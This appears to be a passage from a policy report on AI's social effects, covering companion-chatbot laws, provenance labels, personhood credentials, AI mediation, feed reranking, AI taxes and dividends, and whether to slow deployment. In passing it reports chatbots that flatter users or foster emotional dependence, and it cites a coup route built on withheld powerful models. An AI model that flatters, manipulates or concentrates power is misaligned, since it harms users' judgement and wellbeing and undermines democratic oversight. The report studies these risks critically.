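People may also disagree about whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) reports that in 2023 about one in five US adults believed some AI was already sentient (able to have feelings). Thirty-eight percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 percent supported a ban on creating it. Some people must have supported both, which is consistent because someone can oppose creating a being and still want to protect it once it exists.

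This disagreement could divide families and friends as well as political parties. Suppose a widower regards his AI companion as a person, and his daughter thinks it is a program that takes his money. He might feel that a law shutting it down would kill a friend, while she would think the law protected a vulnerable man. Jedlička expects such attachment to lead some people to campaign on behalf of AI systems.

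Sympathy for AI systems could also weaken resistance to the disempowerment of ordinary people, because some people would see limits on AI as cruelty. If governments let AI systems own property, people's share of economic power could shrink further. But a survey about hypothetical machines can't show how many people would campaign for them, and most people who are fond of a chatbot may never see its treatment as a political cause.

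### Acting before the leverage is gone

Jedlička's main disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about timing. Jedlička expects people to react early, because the mere prospect of advanced AI can make them organise. Kulveit and colleagues think each step will look attractive at the time and that those who hold back will lose out to competitors. In their view, people may have too little power left to reverse course by the time they want to.

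Citizens could lose their leverage sooner than people expect. In an invented example, a government collects 100 in revenue, and its citizens demand a health service that costs 30. If the government refuses, half of all workers will strike for a year, and it will lose half of the revenue that depends on work.

| Revenue that depends on work | Loss from the strike | Cheaper choice for the government |
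|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | Provide the health service |
| 70 | 35 | Provide the health service |
| 50 | 25 | Refuse |
| 10 | 5 | Refuse |

The threat of a strike stops working once less than 60 of the revenue depends on work. At that point, most people could still have jobs and feel as important as ever. Elections would give them another way to press their demand, but only if the government still had to respect the result.

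Workers can win limits on AI by acting while employers still need them. In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. It is less clear whether such gains would last once the studios could manage without writers.

The institutions that kept the peace in the Indian ports Jha studied, even after the trade had gone, took centuries to build, but people may have only a decade or two to win rights that will survive the loss of their bargaining power.

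## What could be done to shape these effects, and does any of it work?

A few remedies have had good results in randomised trials, and most of these change what people read or how a chatbot talks to them. Governments have acted fastest on companion chatbots, but none has shown that its rules lead people to spend more time with each other. Almost all remedies for the larger worries about social status and power are still proposals.

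### Rules for companion chatbots

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to refer users who mention suicide to crisis services. Most add protections for minors, such as limits on sexual content and emotional manipulation.

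California and New York have since gone further. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a California law signed on 10 September. From July 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new one, and switch off its long-term memory for children by default. They must also find out each user's age or treat everyone as a child. From January 2027, New York's new law will ban a dozen chatbot features for under-18s, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

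China's rule, in force since 15 July 2026, also covers adults. It forbids companies from designing services that induce emotional dependence or replace real relationships, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Companies must remind users to take a break after two hours and may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

Experiments support some of these rules better than others. The ban on flattery has decent support, because flattering chatbots made people less willing to mend quarrels and slightly less satisfied with their social lives. The ban on claiming emotions does too, because people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became more attached to warm chatbots that claimed to have them. But letting a chatbot remember earlier conversations made almost no difference in the same trial, so California's memory rule may achieve little. All the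 participants in these experiments were adults, and children may react differently.

All twelve states require that users be told they are talking to a machine, but this may do little for people who already know it. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and that a reminder could make a lonely person feel lonelier. They didn't test this in a trial. Disclosure is also meant to protect people who have been fooled.

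None of these rules seems likely to increase contact between people. Warm and cold chatbots had the same effect on users' social health. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat daily with the companion Replika or to play word games for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on social health or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), though a trial with 183 participants could have missed a small effect.

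The rules also mostly don't address the practical use of AI that Zhao and colleagues linked to lost contact. China's rule exempts work assistants and question-answering tools. California's definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, but a ban on flattery won't lead someone who needs help with a spreadsheet to ask a colleague. An assistant could suggest doing so, much as *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes that companion apps guide users back towards other people. Whether users would take the suggestion is unknown.

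Official figures may not help much in judging what works. From July 2027, companies must tell California how many times they referred users to crisis services, according to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. A rise could mean that more users were in distress or that companies had become better at noticing it, and the count does not measure users' friendships.

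China's rule has already distressed some users. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Around the day the rule took effect, both shut down the characters that users had created, after giving about ten days' notice. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Doubao's owner directed users to another of its apps, and smaller apps kept running, so some users probably moved to those. According to Just Security, children can also get round the age rules by registering with an adult's ID.

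Researchers could also use the shutdown to compare people who lost a companion with similar users of apps that kept their companions, asking both groups a year later how often they see friends. That would show the effect of losing a companion, which may differ from the effect of never having had one.

Age checks burden adults too, because a company can't identify children without checking everyone. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't involve a government ID and to delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

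### Labels of origin

A label of origin records where a picture or video came from. Under the main industry standard, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record to the file, and anyone who alters the file without updating the record invalidates the signature. The European Union, California and China all have laws requiring some form of disclosure or marking for AI-generated media. Weyl, Evans and White, in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, think that signed records combined with invisible watermarks can establish a file's origin with high confidence.

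That may be right for files that carry both a signed record and a watermark. But a screenshot doesn't keep the signed record, and people who run an AI model on their own computers can often switch off the watermark. So a missing label doesn't show whether AI made something, and people may not realise this. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people think the false headlines without warnings were more accurate. Labels can also hurt honest publishers, because readers tend to trust news less when it carries an AI label.

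Labels that prove a recording is genuine look more promising than labels that mark fakes, because honest people have a reason to keep them. They could help a bystander who films a police beating but has no reputation that would lead people to believe her. But the label would have to prove that a real camera took the video without revealing whose camera it was, or she might not dare to publish it.

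### Proving that a user is a person

Weyl and colleagues also support personhood credentials, which let someone prove that she is a unique human without saying who she is. In a typical design, an office checks her identity once and puts a credential on her phone. When she joins a website, her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving one fact without revealing others. The proof shows that she has a valid credential and hasn't already used it there, but doesn't reveal her name. Two websites also can't link her accounts by comparing their records of the credential.

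This would make synthetic consensus more expensive. An operator who wanted 5,000 personas would need 5,000 people's credentials. If people rented theirs out for $10 each (a hypothetical price), that would cost $50,000. But the 50 invented residents in the earlier example of a new road would cost only $500, so a town council could still be misled. A credential also can't show that its holder wrote a post herself.

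The main objection is about privacy. The office that issues credentials has to know who people are, and a hostile government could refuse them to its critics. Even if the cryptography works, websites might start asking for credentials where they aren't needed, and people without one would be shut out of much of public life. India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, shows how serious exclusion can be. It covers more than 1.3 billion people and helped many of them get bank accounts, but Weyl and colleagues report that failed identity checks have also denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest. If a system of that size failed for 1 person in 100, it would shut out 13 million people.

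Weyl and colleagues suggest that two trusted friends could vouch for a newcomer instead of the system using fingerprints. But this favours people with the right friends, and someone who got a few fake members in could use them to vouch for more.

The company World already runs such a system. It scans people's irises to issue proofs of personhood and has verified more than ten million people. In 2025, a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya. No one has yet tested whether these credentials make people trust strangers more.

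### AI as a mediator

The best-known attempt to use AI to help people agree is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group in Britain wrote down an opinion on a public question. A language model then drafted several statements of the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, to pick a winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

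Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time. Their opinions also converged, with agreement rising by about 8 percentage points. The revised statements noticeably reflected dissenters' criticisms rather than just the majority's view.

The human mediators were ordinary participants, so a professional might have done better than the machine. The members of a group also never talked to each other, so they could agree on a statement about childcare without learning that the people on the other side were decent, as they can in a real meeting. The machine may also produce agreement by writing vague statements. A group that agrees on "fair and affordable childcare" still has to decide who pays for it.

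Real-world uses have been larger but harder to evaluate. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county voted on about 4,000 proposals for the area's future, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped summarise the results. Participants agreed on far more than national politics would suggest. But they had chosen to take part, and there was no comparison town, so nobody can tell whether the exercise changed how residents got along.

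Taiwan has the longest experience with online tools for finding agreement. After protesters occupied its parliament in 2014, volunteers introduced Pol.is, which groups people by how they vote on statements and picks out the statements that win support across the groups. Weyl and colleagues credit such tools with moving divisive questions towards rough consensus. Taiwan also had skilled volunteers and an outside threat that gave people a reason to cooperate, so another country might not get the same result.

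People may not want an AI mediator either. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans and found they were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people. If only AI enthusiasts take part, the group will agree on things that the rest of the public never discussed.

### Changing the feed

Platforms could also change which posts people see. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign with 1,256 users who installed a browser extension. For ten days, a language model scored the political posts in each user's feed for hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic acts. The extension moved posts with this content down the feed for some users and up for others.

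Users who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this shift to about three years of change in American feelings between the parties. That is a good result for ten days, especially since the feelings of people who left Facebook for five extra weeks hardly changed.

Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The effect across society could also be larger than the trial suggests. The trial changed only the participating readers' feeds, so people who wrote hostile posts kept nearly all their audience. If a platform changed everyone's feed, those writers would lose attention and might tone down their posts, or they might take their followers to another platform. Somebody would have to decide what counts as hostile, and a government might want the definition to include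 harsh criticism of its ministers.

Community Notes, which X adopted in 2021 and Meta and TikTok have copied, relies on users instead of a central judge to correct posts. Users propose a correction, and the platform displays it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Weyl and colleagues report that a note roughly halves further sharing, so its overall effect depends heavily on timing. If a post gets 80 percent of its shares before the note appears, halving the rest cuts the total by only 10 percent.

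### Taxes on AI

Governments could tax AI to replace the revenue they would lose if people earned less. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens (small pieces of text) that a language model processes. At a rate of 10 percent, $20 of AI use would bring in $2. The cloud companies whose computers run the models would check the token count. The money would go to the country where people use the AI, so a country with no AI companies would still get some.

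The token tax proposal has two gaps. First, people who run a model on their own machines would be hard to tax, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Second, the proposal would exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced all its accountants with AI would therefore pay no token tax on that AI, although replacing workers with AI is what shrinks the tax base.

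A tax on profits or wealth would reach those gains more directly, but companies can shift profits to low-tax countries and rich people can move. Trammell and Patel therefore want a global tax on capital, which would need an agreement that governments have never come close to reaching.

### Dividends and public shares

A government could instead give everyone a share of the proceeds. Alaska has done this with oil since 1982, paying each resident an annual dividend from a public fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the dividend didn't reduce employment overall, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. This is reassuring about small payments but is weak evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to live on.

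A common objection is that a payment doesn't give people power, because they can't threaten to withhold anything from the government that sends it. The cash-transfer trials partly support this view, since Americans who received $1,000 a month didn't become more politically active. Alaska's history supports it more strongly. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend to about half of what the usual formula would have paid, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could, because the money needed the legislature's approval every year. Voters were furious, and in 2018 they used their votes, a power the dividend hadn't given them, to elect a candidate who promised larger payments.

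Public ownership of shares in AI companies might do more, because shares come with votes as well as income. It would also narrow the gap in wealth. In the earlier example, the Harts owned 90 percent of the capital and the Lopezes 10 percent. If a public fund took 30 percent of each family's capital and paid the income to both equally, the Lopezes' share of all capital income would rise from 10 to 22 percent, though the Harts would still receive about three and a half times as much.

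But officials would cast the fund's votes. A government that depended on dividends from AI companies would also have less reason to restrain them, and could become the kind of rentier state that Drago and Laine fear. Norway has managed this danger so far, with most of its adults employed.

Giving the shares directly to citizens would avoid this, but citizens might sell them. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, often because they needed the money, and a few buyers soon controlled much of the economy. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also stop families from selling their shares to pay for something urgent, such as an operation.

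### A human who can say no

Fees, quotas and oral examinations protect institutions from large volumes of generated text, but citizens also need protection from institutions that use AI to judge them. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a general right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Where an exception allows such a decision, they can usually ask for a human review.

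Human review is often a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They tend to defer to the algorithm, and are often wrong when they overrule it. Officials who have to approve many cases quickly won't catch many errors.

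Even successful appeals may change little. From 2015, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to demand repayments from welfare recipients based on averaged income. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, and in 2017 one tribunal member ruled that the method was unlawful. The government didn't challenge these rulings or apply them to anyone else, and because the tribunal didn't publish them, other recipients never heard of them. The system ran until 2019 and produced hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. To help more than the person who appeals, a right of appeal seems to need published rulings and a duty to correct everyone's case when one person wins.

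Appeals also take staff time, and AI could lead to many more of them. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year, 2 percent of people appeal, and each appeal takes an official two hours. About 25 full-time staff could handle them. If AI made appeals so easy to write that 20 percent of people appealed, the agency would need 250. A large agency could afford that, but a government that had adopted AI to save money would be tempted to use AI to decide the appeals too.

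### Finding out what works

Most of these options lack evidence because nobody collected it. One of the cheaper ways to collect it is a standing panel, which questions the same people year after year. When researchers measure a change in generalized trust by surveying two different groups of 3,000 people, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. If they question the same 3,000 people twice, and the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 1.7 points. A panel can also show whether the people who became less trusting were the ones who had started to use AI more.

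Surveys would need more specific questions to track these effects. Existing ones seldom ask whom people turned to first when they last needed help, or whether they have stopped trusting strangers in general or only voices on the phone. Countries would need to agree on such indicators soon, because they cannot collect 2026 data later.

Companies hold the data on how people use AI, and governments can make them share it. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms and search engines, though it wasn't written with chatbots in mind. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and limit their companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, according to Just Security, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

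Governments could learn even more by introducing programmes in a random order. When Mexico began paying poor families to keep their children in school in 1997, it couldn't reach every village at once, so it chose at random which of about 500 villages would start first. Comparing them with the villages that joined later gave unusually good evidence that the programme worked. An education ministry that planned to put AI tutors in every school could do the same, and compare after a year how often pupils with and without tutors helped each other with homework. AI companies could also release new features in randomly chosen towns a few months before others, and in both cases the only drawback would be a short wait for some people.

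The American state laws may allow a rougher comparison, since some states have them and others don't. The comparison will fail if companies decide it is simpler to offer the same version of a chatbot in every state.

### Should deployment slow down?

The main argument for slowing AI down is that institutions take a long time to adapt. Britain did not make school compulsory until more than a century after its first cotton mills opened. Irwin and colleagues point to "Engels' pause", the roughly forty years from 1790 in which British output per worker grew while real wages stagnated. AI may change more in less time, and some losses would be hard to reverse. A delay would also give people more time to secure rights while they still have bargaining power.

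Governments can act quickly when they want to. Weyl and colleagues report that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and that within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer. They think AI is advancing faster than institutions can keep up, but they recommend investing far more in institutions rather than holding back AI.

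That points to the first objection to a slowdown, which is that extra time achieves nothing by itself. British workers got sickness insurance because they organised and politicians acted. A five-year delay in which nobody did either would leave society just as unprepared. A delay also harms people AI could have helped sooner, such as a tenant who can't afford a lawyer or a patient whose treatment arrives later. And if one country slows down alone, its people may end up using AI that another country built to its own rules.

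One objection to slowing deployment is that companies could keep building stronger models without releasing them, leaving a few people with sole use of the best systems. Davidson and colleagues describe this as one route to a coup. Slowing both development and deployment would be safer, but much harder to enforce.

There is little historical evidence on whether a technology's social effects can be shaped. The US government stopped licensing new television stations from 1948 to 1952 while it dealt with interference between signals, so towns without television had to wait. In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow used such differences in timing to show that television had reduced voting, and estimated that it explained between a quarter and a half of the decline in turnout since the 1950s. By the time he measured this effect, Americans had been watching television for half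 a century.

Slowing AI's rollout seems most useful when it is staggered and someone measures its social effects. A general pause is harder to justify on social grounds alone, unless governments commit in advance to how they will use the time.

### Which options have the best evidence?

The table lists the options from strongest to weakest evidence. The order says nothing about how much each would matter if it worked.

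| Option | Best evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moving hostile posts down the feed | Randomised trial in real feeds | Lasting effects, and effects when everyone's feed changes |
| AI mediation | Randomised trials in online groups | Effects on people who meet, and on real decisions |
| Less flattering, less warm chatbots | Randomised trials with adults | Any effect on contact, and trials with children |
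| Community Notes | Comparisons of posts with and without notes | Effects on trust or hostility |
| Dividends | Four decades in Alaska | Payments large enough to live on |
| Human review and appeal | Case studies, many of them discouraging | Comparisons of different kinds of review |
| Labels of origin | Experiments with warnings and AI labels, with mixed results | Effects of signed records in daily use |

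The table leaves out the companion chatbot laws as a whole, personhood credentials, token taxes, public ownership of AI companies and a deliberate slowdown, because nobody has tested whether they achieve their social aims. The laws and the credentials would be fairly easy to test, since some places already have them. A token tax could start in one country, which would at least show how much it raised and how many people avoided it. But no trial can show whether a dividend or a public shareholding would protect people whose work nobody needed, because every place that could run a trial still needs its workers.
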